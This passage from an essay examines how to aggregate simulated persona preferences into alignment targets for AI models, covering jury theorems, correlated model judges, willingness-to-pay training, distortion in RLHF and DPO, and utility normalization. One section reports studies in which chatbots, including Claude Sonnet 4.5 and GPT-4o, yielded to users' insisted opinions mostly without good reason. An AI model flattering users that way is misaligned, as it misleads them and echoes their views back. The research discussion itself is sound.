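| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | One label per question, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Evidence about an independent fact | People who know the subject | Majority vote |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | Vote shares |
| Authority to decide | A random, representative sample | A rule that people have moral reasons to accept, with majority vote as a starting point |

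OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, is a clear case of extension. According to Coyne, the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Screening applicants this way would make no sense for a panel meant to represent the public.

Coyne recommends different procedures for different kinds of question. Designers can settle a chatbot's tone, experts can give evidence about the dose of a medicine, and a representative body should decide how the model handles political controversies. This division is sensible, but the results still have to be combined, and Coyne acknowledges that somebody must decide how much each procedure counts.

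The citizen-assembly experiment mixes all three purposes. Its appeal to deliberative democracy suggests that the panel has authority, its vote shares are suited to serving as evidence about public opinion, and its instructions about how partisan each persona should be extend the researchers' judgement. Coyne warns that developers who claim to defer to a panel while keeping control can engage in "responsibility laundering", making the public seem partly responsible for harms the developers caused.

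### Personas as evidence

The classic reason to trust a large panel's evidence is another result that Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that it applies when a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and every voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%, independently of the others. As the group grows, in odd numbers to avoid ties, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven and about 98% in a group of 101.

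The margin of victory also carries information. If each voter is right with probability p and the two options were equally likely at the start, the odds that a majority with a margin of m votes is right are

(p / (1 − p))^m

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example in which fourteen advisers are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six.

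The theorem requires a correct answer, and it is doubtful that a preference between a kayak and a carbon tax has one. The question of which one most Americans prefer does have a correct answer. If each of the hundred personas has a 60% chance of voting with that majority, the formula gives odds of nearly a million to one that their 67 to 33 vote for B over C is right. That figure is not credible, because it assumes that the personas make independent errors.

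The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who never influence one another can still share evidence or habits of thought that make them wrong on the same questions, so their errors are not independent. Personas that run on one model share nearly everything except the prompt. Suppose the model leads each persona to the right answer 70% of the time on 80% of questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest. One persona is then right 62% of the time overall. The majority of a very large panel is right on almost all of the first group of questions and wrong on almost all of the second, so its accuracy levels off at 80%.

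Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the cost of shared errors among nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges gave about 2.2 effective votes, and no number of additional similar judges would raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected count of less than one if their errors had been independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. These judges were different models, so personas on a single model may well make even more correlated errors.

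Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested how well language models predict public opinion. They count a model as worth r respondents if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as a poll of r random people. On 961 questions from older surveys, sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each, and all of them combined were worth 25. Having a model play sixteen personas did not consistently give better predictions than asking it what percentage of people would choose each answer.

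Simulating a hundred personas may therefore tell us little more about the public than asking a model one well-phrased question. Giving the model real answers helped more. On a set of recent American polls, the best model on its own was as informative as 31 respondents. That rose to 33 when it was combined with twelve other models, and to 38.5 when its prompt included the real results of three other questions from the same poll.

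### Personas as an authority

If the panel has authority, its members matter for who they are as well as for what they know. Coyne thinks a group of annotators can gain authority if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the designers agree to be bound by them. Members who represent the public in the same way have the same claim to be heard, which favours equal votes. A rule that let 15 personas with intense preferences outweigh the other 85 would need a reason that the 85 could accept.

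Coyne notes that majority rule can give even the losers a reason to comply, especially when they will have other chances to win. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared standard personas with real people in three American surveys. The personas' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers as in people's. Coyne's defence therefore fits personas badly, because a persona that loses on taxes is more likely than a real citizen to lose on other issues too.

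Even with better simulation, I do not see how a panel of personas could bind anybody. The census row behind a persona describes a real person, but that person does not know about the vote and cannot refuse, explain or change it. The persona will not live with the result. The designers can also rewrite the prompt and run the panel again until they like the answer, so they never give up control. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) instead proposes giving each citizen an AI agent that votes according to its owner's preferences. Any authority those agents had would come from the citizens who appointed them.

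A defender can reply that the personas only predict what a legitimate assembly would decide. In that case they are evidence again, and even an accurate prediction can't replace the assembly's decision, just as a court that could predict a jury's verdict would still have to hold the trial.

The predictions are also poor so far. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, recreated a 2017 South Korean assembly on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They gave each of 498 agents the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real survey respondent. Among real participants who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start and 59.2% at the end. The simulated assembly ended with a majority for stopping on all six models the researchers ran. Jang and colleagues conclude that simulated participants should not stand in for a public in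 policy decisions, though they may help to bring out arguments for people to consider.

### One conversation at a time

Even a perfect target might not shape what individual users see. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a user sees one conversation, not the model's average behaviour across the population. Chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, so each user hears their own opinion back even though the answers as a whole look diverse.

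A chatbot can match a distributional target exactly by agreeing with everybody. Suppose each of the one hundred personas on the panel tells such a chatbot its favourite outcome. The chatbot endorses A in 52 conversations, C in 33 and B in 15, the same split as the panel's. This match can be misleading, because the chatbot has no preferences of its own and has given nobody a reason to reconsider.

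Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to admit the limits of a view, point out disagreement, and change position only for a reason. They tested this in short conversations where a user made a contested claim and then insisted on it without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's position in 73.2% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4% of 100. Only 18.4% of Claude's changes of position and 11.2% of GPT-4o's had a good reason behind them.

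The test was small, used prompts written by the researchers, and covered models that are no longer current. The coders also counted unclear cases as giving in, so the reported share of changes with a good reason is probably too low, although the paper calls it an upper bound. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that aggregation remains necessary. By their argument, researchers working on utility control should check that a retrained model keeps the panel's preferences when a user objects, as well as that it chooses the right option on a questionnaire.

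### What fills the gap without a target

The main reply to all these critics is that a model will have preferences even if developers don't aggregate a panel's preferences into a target, because its training data and the developers' other decisions will shape them. GPT-4o's implied exchange rate between American and Japanese lives, for example, came from its training, and no public body chose it. Coyne makes the related point that letting designers extend their own judgement risks elitism and paternalism because it leaves power with "an arbitrary few".

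Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that a good assistant should stay neutral on such questions, so it needs no ranking of lives or taxes. Neutrality works for a model that gives advice, but not for an agent that divides a city's repair budget, since every division favours somebody. Stakeholders also need a procedure for settling disputes about the norms themselves. If most of them want an assistant to refuse a request and the rest object, they must vote, bargain or give somebody a veto, all of which are ways of aggregating preferences.

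Another advantage of an explicit rule is that people can inspect it. When researchers publish the votes, a critic can apply a different rule and see which outcomes change rank. Preferences that a model learns in training, such as GPT-4o's exchange rate, are much harder to find.

Inspection is of limited use, however, to people who cannot change the result. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) recommends giving affected communities the results in plain language, an account of what the model cannot capture, and a formal opportunity to contest the interpretation. Developers could follow this advice by publishing a persona panel's target as a draft and letting a representative group of real people reject or amend it. The personas would save reviewers much of the work of comparing hundreds of outcomes, and any authority the final target had would come from the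 reviewers.

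## Whether strength of preference can be read from choices

To apply mean utility, researchers need to know how much each persona cares, and advocates of majority vote doubt that this can be learned from choices. When researchers fit utilities to a persona's repeated choices, the sizes of the gaps between those utilities measure how consistently the persona chose, rather than how much it cares.

### What a fitted gap measures

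If a persona picks X over Y 99% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model puts X 4.6 units above Y. If it picks X 70% of the time, the gap is 0.85. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds (99 to 1 and 7 to 3), and nothing else about the persona affects it. A persona that always takes $11 over $10 therefore gets a larger gap than one that agonises over whether to close a local hospital and decides against it 70% of the time.

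The argument for inferring strength of preference from choices comes from the study of perception. People who compare two weights make more mistakes when the weights are nearly equal, so the rate of mistakes indicates how large the difference is. In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Thurstone extended this idea to attitudes and preferences. The inference works as long as every comparison is about equally noisy.

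Some comparisons are easier than others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two improvements to a chatbot's answers. One corrects an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everybody prefers the improved answer in both cases, so the fitted utility gaps are about the same. The spelling comparison is easy because the answers are otherwise identical, and whatever makes a reader's judgement vary affects both equally. A Thurstonian model of the kind Mazeika and colleagues use cannot represent this shared variation, because it draws the two utilities independently.

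There is some evidence that language models' consistency also depends on how different the options are. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) tested eight models on dilemmas between two values, with five versions of each dilemma. The models answered most consistently when the two values, such as hedonism and universalism, were far apart in a standard psychological scheme, and least consistently when they were neighbours, such as security and universalism. Options that differ more may also matter more, but the spelling mistake shows that this isn't always true.

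A 70% rate can also arise in several ways. The persona may have a mild preference for X. It may have two firm rankings, using one that favours X on 70% of occasions and one that favours Y on the rest. Chawla and colleagues found that models often seem to do this. Or it may choose at random 60% of the time and firmly choose X otherwise. Chawla and colleagues allow for this last possibility because models' answers to hard ethical cases often contain a refusal to choose or a statement that the choice is random. If a persona chooses at random on a fifth of occasions, it can choose X at most 90% of the time, and its fitted gap cannot exceed 2.2, however strong its preference.

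### Personas that never waver

When a persona always picks the same option, the fitted utility gap between the options has no upper limit, so something other than the persona's answers has to set it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) limit the gap by penalising large utilities and, in one experiment, by adding a few imaginary answers split evenly between the options. With one imaginary answer added for each option, a persona that picks X in all of 20 trials would get a gap of log 21, or 3.0. If the same persona picked X in all of 200 trials, the gap would be log 201, or 5.3. The gap therefore depends partly on how many questions the researchers ask, even when the persona stays the same.

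Sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, has a similar effect. The model computes a score for each possible answer and divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes the model a standard random utility model when it gives a one-word answer to a fixed prompt. The odds between two answers then depend only on the difference between their divided scores. Halving the temperature doubles that difference, for example from 0.85 to 1.69, which turns a 70% choice into an 84% choice. At a temperature of zero, the persona always picks X.

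Changing only the temperature multiplies all the gaps by the same factor, which would not affect the order of the means. In a finite sample, though, a low temperature makes many preferences look unanimous, so mild ones can't be told from strong ones. *LLM Voting* (2024) tried to find a temperature at which simulated voters dividing a city budget matched human voters, but no setting kept their votes both as varied as people's and close to people's preferences.

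Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, between 31% and 43% of the dilemmas got a different answer in at least one of their five versions. A researcher who counts changes of wording as noise will therefore estimate smaller utility gaps between options than one who uses a single wording.

Measured preference strength also depends on the model that plays the personas. Wang and colleagues define "preference strength" as the average distance of the fitted choice probabilities from 50%. Across 20 models, which had to carry out the tasks they chose, this measure rose with general capability. Mazeika and colleagues also found larger models more decisive, and interpret this as a sign that their preferences are more complete. If consistency measured how much a citizen cares, switching to a more capable model would make the simulated citizens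 care more across issues.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum think developers should ask for strength of preference directly. They prove that no training method that uses only a record of which response is better can always find the developer's preferred model. The proof needs just two models and two prompts:

1. The first model gives the better response to one prompt, and the second model gives the better response to the other.
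2. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, but they disagree about which prompt matters more. They therefore prefer different models.
3. Their recorded comparisons are identical, so any method selects the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

The theorem assumes that each comparison records only which option is preferred. It does not rule out learning the strength of preferences from repeated, noisy choices, which is why the spelling example is important to the argument. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, which cannot show how consistent a choice is. Researchers with a persona panel can repeat the question, but they still have to show that more consistent choices reflect stronger preferences.

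The proposed remedy is to ask people for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labelers gave these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot responses, and reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. Some of the amounts are measured relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone. On new pairs, the model trained on amounts predicted them with 55.92% lower squared error than the model trained on choices.

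This shows that the amounts contain learnable information that the choices lack, but not that the amounts measure what the labelers care about. A model trained on amounts has an obvious advantage in predicting them. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts do not follow the bell-shaped logistic curve that the Bradley–Terry model implies. But Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic curve for the noise on a single pair, not for the gaps across thousands of different pairs.

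Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model. The training experiments compare DPO with a version that uses the amounts.

| Experiment | Choices only | With amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model that the labeler prefers (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Same, where the methods disagree (48 cases) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Favours the better response, real data | 51.1% | 51.6% |
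| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where the difference is only style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

In the first two rows, the candidate models differed on only three prompts, so the labelers could judge each model as a whole. On real data, the model trained on amounts did better on important differences but worse on style, which is a change of priorities rather than a general improvement. In a further experiment, a reward model supplied the "true" preferences, and training on amounts achieved a 50% higher average reward. However, the reward model gave exact amounts, which human labelers could not do.

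The amount people would pay for an outcome can misrepresent how much they care about it when they differ in wealth. Suppose the nurse in Ohio has a household income of $40,000 and would pay $400 a year to prevent a carbon tax, while an executive with a household income of $400,000 would pay $2,000 a year to have one. Adding the amounts favours the tax by $1,600. Yet the nurse would give up 1% of her income and the executive only 0.5% of his, so she may well care more.

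Whitfill and Slocum assume that an extra dollar always has the same value. This is reasonable for their purpose, because they model one developer's preferences and state that they are not combining the preferences of a society. They do divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. For a panel, this would remove differences in wealth, but also any real difference in how strongly personas feel overall.

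### Distortion

Even if choices reveal strength imperfectly, the loss might be small. Social choice theorists measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a rule achieves. A rule with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average. On the panel of one hundred, the best outcome, B, has a mean utility of 1.925 and the majority's choice, A, has a mean of 0.52, so the ratio for that panel is 3.7.

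Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate distortion for methods of training language models. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. A parameter β, the same for everyone, sets how reliably people choose what they value more. If people pick an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99% of trials, β is 4.6. When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

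(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For a β of 4.6 this is about 2.3, so even the best method might achieve only 43% of the possible average utility.

Suppose that 18.7% of people value one option at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that option at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The enthusiasts choose their option 99% of the time, and the majority, whose preference is a tenth as strong, chooses against it 61% of the time. These choices cancel out, so every pair of options splits 50–50. No method can identify the enthusiasts' option, although its average utility is 2.3 times that of any other. The information is lost because the choice curve flattens for strong preferences, which also limits the influence of decisive people in a pooled fit.

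The results for particular methods depend on whether the trained model has to stay close to the original one, as it usually does in practice.

| Method | No limit on change | Must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About β/2, the best possible | About β/2 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback, and DPO | At least about β, at most on the order of β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

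Nash learning does well because its model has to match or beat every permitted rival in head-to-head comparisons, including the rival with the highest average utility. The exponential result for the other methods comes from an example with three responses. In that example, most comparisons involve a popular response that the original model almost never gives, so the trained model has to choose between the other two. The fitted reward ranks those two by how they did against the popular response, and can favour one that only a tiny minority likes.

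*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, softens this criticism. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the original model gives. When the two match, a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback that caps the rewards has a distortion on the order of β, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. According to the paper's plain-language summary, the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

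Actual losses can be far smaller than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the ratio for the worst-served group averaged 1.28. It fell to 1.08 with a method that can serve different groups different coffees. These results may not carry over to issues such as abortion, which people usually feel more strongly about than coffee.

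Distortion also depends on a zero point that can't be inferred from choices. Adding 1 to every utility in the panel of one hundred changes no preference but lowers the ratio for A from 3.7 to 1.9. A small distortion is reassuring only if zero means something, such as an outcome that does a person no good.

For persona panels, the limit on what one comparison per person can reveal matters less than the assumption that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they do, researchers can question each persona repeatedly and find the outcome with the highest mean utility, which brings the distortion down to 1. If choices are perfectly consistent, repeating a question adds nothing. Gölz and colleagues note the classic result that, for such voters, the distortion of any rule that picks a single winner grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options, even with utilities on a common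 range. More capable models answer more consistently, so their personas' choices may reveal less about strength of preference.

### Ratings, trade-offs and lotteries

Ratings are the easiest alternative to choices. A persona could score every outcome from 1 to 5, and the researchers would average the scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, object that such scores are ordinal, because nobody knows whether a rater sees the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

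Even if the steps on a rating scale were equal, rounding could reverse a preference. Suppose a rater rounds each utility up to the next whole number. One system always produces stories worth 3.0, which get a 3. Another produces stories worth 2.1 and 3.1 equally often, which get a 3 and a 4. The second system has the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3, but the lower average utility, 2.6 against 3.0. A continuous scale avoids the rounding, but different raters may still use it differently.

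Trade-offs between quantities can show strength of preference without a rating scale. If a persona would accept a carbon tax in return for eleven extra days of holiday a year but not for ten, avoiding the tax is worth between ten and eleven days to that persona. The estimate depends on where the persona's answer switches, not on how consistently it answers on either side.

Health economists use this approach with people. In a time trade-off, participants choose between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in full health. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) tested a version that also covers conditions people consider worse than death. On average, its 121 participants valued the mildest condition at 0.946, which makes ten years in it equal to about nine and a half in full health. They valued the worst at −0.104, slightly worse than death.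 Nearly all found the task easy to understand. Years of life are also more evenly distributed than dollars, though an extra year may still matter more to one person than to another.

Mazeika and colleagues derived GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives in a related way. They fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good,

U(N) = a · log N + b

and worked out which quantities of two goods have the same utility. The same procedure could run separately for each persona. It is less certain that the answers would have clear switching points. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) gave eight models six kinds of trade-off with rising stakes. The stakes had a statistically significant effect on choices in 23 of the 48 combinations, and only 15 of those had a switching point within the range tested.

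Choices between lotteries also yield utility gaps that do not depend on how consistent the choices are, but these gaps mix strength of preference with attitudes to risk. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of lotteries came closer to expected utility in more capable models. This is the best evidence that fitted gaps carry more information than a ranking, because arbitrary gaps would not generally put a coin toss midway between its two prizes. The evidence is limited, since a scale can get many lotteries roughly right just by placing them somewhere between their prizes.

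### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting charges voters more credits to express stronger preferences. Each voter gets the same budget of credits and can cast several votes on one issue, but n votes cost n² credits. With 100 credits, a persona can cast ten votes on one issue or five votes on each of four. If it cares about two issues in the ratio 3 to 4, and each vote has the same chance of changing either result, its best plan is to cast votes in the same ratio, with six on one and eight on the other, which cost 36 and 64 credits. If every vote cost the same, the persona would do best to spend all its credits on the issue it cares about more.

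*A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) notes that the argument assumes a particular model of rational voting and no collusion among voters. Two personas that each care about a different issue would normally cast ten votes each for their own issue. If they agree to split their credits between both issues, each issue gets about fourteen votes. Personas that answer in separate conversations cannot make such deals, an advantage over human voters. But equal budgets give a persona with strong feelings about everything no more influence than one that hardly cares about anything. Quadratic voting thus shows which issues matter most to a persona, but not whether they matter more to that persona than to others.

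People seem to find quadratic voting acceptable. In *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024), participants used quadratic or ranked ballots to decide questions about AI governance. Average satisfaction was 3.89 and 4.17 out of 5 in the two quadratic groups, and 3.96 and 3.93 in the two ranked groups. These scores do not show whether the votes matched how strongly people felt.

### Comparing personas with the people they imitate

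All these methods assume that a persona's answers resemble those of the person it represents. Most tests of this assumption have used prices. In *Pay What LLM Wants*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2025) had three models imitate 522 South Koreans in their thirties, using 65 facts about each. The real participants had said whether they would attend an exhibition and a concert, and what they would pay if they could name their price.

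The personas matched people's yes-or-no answers between 55% and 81% of the time, apart from one result of 38%. They matched the exact amount only 4% to 22% of the time, or 16% to 34% when the models were given each person's real answers to the earlier questions. Exact matching is a harsh test because it treats a near miss the same as a large error. But the personas' amounts also clustered at a few prices, while people's varied widely. The models did better on group patterns, such as whether a given trait raises or lowers what people will pay.

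*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) also cites earlier research in which standard GPT models' estimates of willingness to pay were often inaccurate or had the wrong sign, so that a feature people would pay for appeared to put them off. Training on people's choices within the same product category corrected the sign and the rough size. Adding biographical detail may not be enough. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), which covers a pricing task, reports earlier evidence of only weak correlations between people and their simulated twins. Predicting a choice is easier than estimating willingness to pay, and the best model in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025) correctly predicted 77% of people's choices about heating systems.

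*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that simulated people's ratings of whether fees were fair had about the same average as real people's but varied less. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), simulated ratings of trust in the health system also clustered near the middle of the scale. Personas that avoid extreme answers will understate a minority's strong feelings, so their mean rating will match the majority's preference more often than real people's would.

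Nobody appears to have published a comparable test for census personas and outcomes such as a carbon tax. Researchers could run one by asking a sample of real people how many days of holiday would make up for the tax, then asking personas with the same profiles the same question. If the personas' answers did not correlate with the people's, averaging them would make the target more detailed but no more informative about the public.

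## Putting different personas' utilities on one scale

Even if researchers know every persona's cardinal utilities, the average of those utilities is undefined because each persona's unit is arbitrary. In the panel of one hundred, researchers could multiply the utilities of one member of Group 1 by ten, so that A, B and C have values of 10, 5 and 0. The persona would make the same choices as before, even between gambles, but A's mean would rise from 0.52 to 0.61. If they did this for all 52 members of Group 1, A's mean would rise to 5.2 and B's to 4.265. A would then replace B at the top of the target, although no persona's preferences had changed.

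Averaging personas' utilities requires a common unit but not a common zero point. To get a common unit, the researchers normalize the utilities, rescaling each persona's before averaging them.

### Range normalization

The best-known method gives each persona's worst outcome a 0 and its best a 1:

v(x) = (u(x) − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u)

Groups 1 and 2 already use this scale. Group 3's utilities for A, B and C change from 0, 10 and 1 to 0, 1 and 0.1. The means become 0.575 for B, 0.52 for A and 0.345 for C. B still wins, but its lead over A shrinks from 1.405 to 0.055.

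Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived this rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation that starts from Harsanyi's theorem. Harsanyi's weights may depend on anything, so a planner could discount people with "bad taste" or give an unusual minority extra weight. Börgers and Choo look at the rate at which the planner trades one person's chance of their best outcome, rather than their worst, against another person's. They impose three conditions on this rate:

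1. It depends only on the preferences of the two people involved, which rules out extra weight for a minority because it is unusual.
2. It stays the same when preferences change only over redundant outcomes, meaning those that everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the others. This rules out weights that depend on taste.
3. It treats everyone alike.

Together with the Pareto condition, these force the rate to be 1 for every pair of people, which is range normalization with equal weights. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many outcomes as people, so the 373 outcomes in the citizen-assembly experiment would be enough for a panel of up to 62 personas. This limit comes from the method of proof and has no moral significance.

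A practical weakness of range normalization is that it gives an almost indifferent persona as much influence as a passionate one, because it stretches even a tiny gap between a persona's best and worst outcomes to 1. An exactly indifferent persona has to be dropped, since the formula would divide by zero, so even a trivial preference moves a persona from no influence to full influence.

The method also rewards exaggeration. If all 52 members of Group 1 reported a utility of 0 for B instead of 0.5, B's mean would fall to 0.315 and A would win. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online essay, every normalization that respects unanimity is vulnerable to lying unless it makes somebody a dictator. Personas have little reason to lie, but a prompt that tells them to hold strong views could have the same effect.

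### Equal variance

Range normalization looks only at a persona's two extreme outcomes. Equal-variance normalization uses the whole list:

v(x) = (u(x) − mean of u) / (standard deviation of u)

The case for it comes from *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord. The paper is mainly about moral uncertainty, where someone unsure which moral theory is true has to weigh the theories against one another. The theories take the place of personas, and the aim is to give equally credible theories an "equal say".

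One objection to range normalization involves Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony, so saving a few people covers only a tiny part of it. The other theory puts nearly every act at the top or the bottom of its scale. Range normalization makes the two scales equally long, so before weighting by confidence, a single lie counts as much as the whole utilitarian range. Under this rule, Sophie should refuse to lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. In a panel, a persona that cares about only one issue would have a similar advantage over one whose scale includes rare catastrophes.

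Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define equal say geometrically. With two outcomes, each persona's utilities can be plotted as a point on a graph, and personas that are indifferent between the outcomes lie on the diagonal. Indifferent personas have no influence, so a persona's distance from the diagonal measures how much say it has. With more outcomes, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the persona's utilities, so giving every persona the same distance means giving every persona the same variance.

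The argument for equal variance depends on using ordinary straight-line distance. If distance means the largest deviation on any single outcome, the same reasoning supports range normalization, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that their choice isn't obviously correct. Their second argument, based on voting power, is that a small increase in a theory's weight should improve the expected result by the same amount for every theory, by that theory's own measure. Only equal variance achieves this, but if the size of the improvement doesn't matter, the argument supports a different method.

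For the panel of one hundred, equal variance gives means of 0.21 for B, 0.11 for A and −0.32 for C. The order is the same as under range normalization, but on longer lists the methods can differ sharply. Suppose one persona values a single outcome out of 373 at 1 and the rest at 0, while another values half of them at 1 and half at 0. The gap between 1 and 0 is about 19 standard deviations for the first persona and 2 for the second, so the first outweighs nine personas like the second when its favourite outcome is compared with any other. A defender of equal variance can reply that the first persona has no influence on comparisons among the other 372.

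In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson shows that equal variance can recommend a sequence of choices that is worse, according to every theory under consideration, than the opposite choices. He finds the same fault in the Borda rule.

### Shared anchors and no rescaling

A third method picks two outcomes and fixes their utilities for the whole panel:

v(x) = (u(x) − u(bad)) / (u(good) − u(bad))

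Here "good" and "bad" are the same two outcomes for every persona. If Group 3 places them ten times as far apart as the other groups do, that suggests it merely uses larger numbers, and its 10 for B becomes a 1. If all the groups place them equally far apart, Group 3's 10 stays the same.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend something similar for people who rate machine-written text. Giving everybody a scale from 0 to 100 isn't enough, since one rater may use only the bottom tenth. They cite a 2003 proof by Craig Boutilier that averaging is sound if everybody agrees on the best and worst outcomes and gives them the same two numbers, so a single reference text isn't enough. Fixing both ends of the scale works for translation, where a rater can see a correct version and a wrong one, but not for stories, because a story can be good in too many ways.

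Persona panels have the same difficulty. Every persona must at least rank the two anchors in the same order, and no pair drawn from A, B and C meets that condition. Everyone would rank an ordinary day above an asteroid strike, but the gap between them is so large that a carbon tax would occupy a tiny part of the scale, and a small error in measuring the gap would be larger than the tax's effect. A modest anchor, such as a gift of $1,000, avoids this problem but means more to a poor persona than to a rich one.

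Researchers can also leave the utilities as they are. This keeps any real differences in how much personas care, which range and variance normalization remove. It makes sense only if the personas' utilities already share a common unit, such as one set by equal noise in their choices. Otherwise, the personas with the largest numbers get the most influence.

### Adding an outcome to the list

Range and variance both depend on which outcomes the researchers include. Suppose they add a fourth outcome, D, which Group 2 values at −9 and everyone else values at 0. Every persona prefers B to D, and the utilities of A, B and C stay the same.

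| Method | Mean of A | Mean of B | Mean of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling, with or without D | 0.52 | 1.925 | 0.48 |
| Range, without D | 0.52 | 0.575 | 0.345 |
| Range, with D | 0.817 | 0.724 | 0.345 |
| Equal variance, without D | 0.11 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Equal variance, with D | 0.84 | 0.61 | −0.30 |

Under both normalizations, A overtakes B. Group 2's scale now has to extend down to D, so its range-normalized utilities for A, B and C become 0.9, 0.95 and 1. Its preference for B over A shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05. Because group 2 dislikes D so strongly, it loses nearly all its influence over the choice among the other three outcomes, and the panel selects A, which group 2 likes least of the three.

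Arrow noticed this sensitivity in 1951, as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out. That paper instead sets the scale using only the Pareto frontier, which excludes any outcome if another is better for somebody and worse for nobody. B is better than D for everyone, so D would drop out and B would keep its lead. But if a single eccentric persona ranked D first, D would return to the frontier and B could lose its lead.

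Dhillon and Mertens accept that the scale depends on other outcomes because, they argue, nobody can tell how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another without comparing both with something else. In Peitler and Schlag's kindergarten example, four children each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000 in one outcome, and a fifth child recovers in the other. With only these two outcomes, range normalization gives each child a 1 for the preferred one and a 0 for the other, so the extra toys win by four to one. If the list also includes an outcome in which all five children die, the gap between 1,000 and 1,001 toys shrinks to almost nothing and the recovery wins.

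This effect differs from a normalized mean's response to strength of preference. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) gives an example in which one person values three options at 1, 0 and 0, and another values them at 1/3, 1 and 0. The first option has the highest total. If the first person's utility for the second option rises to 1/2, the second option wins, although both people still rank the two as they did before. This also violates Arrow's independence condition, but anyone who wants strength of preference to count will welcome it. The reversal caused by D is harder to defend because nobody's feelings about A or B have changed.

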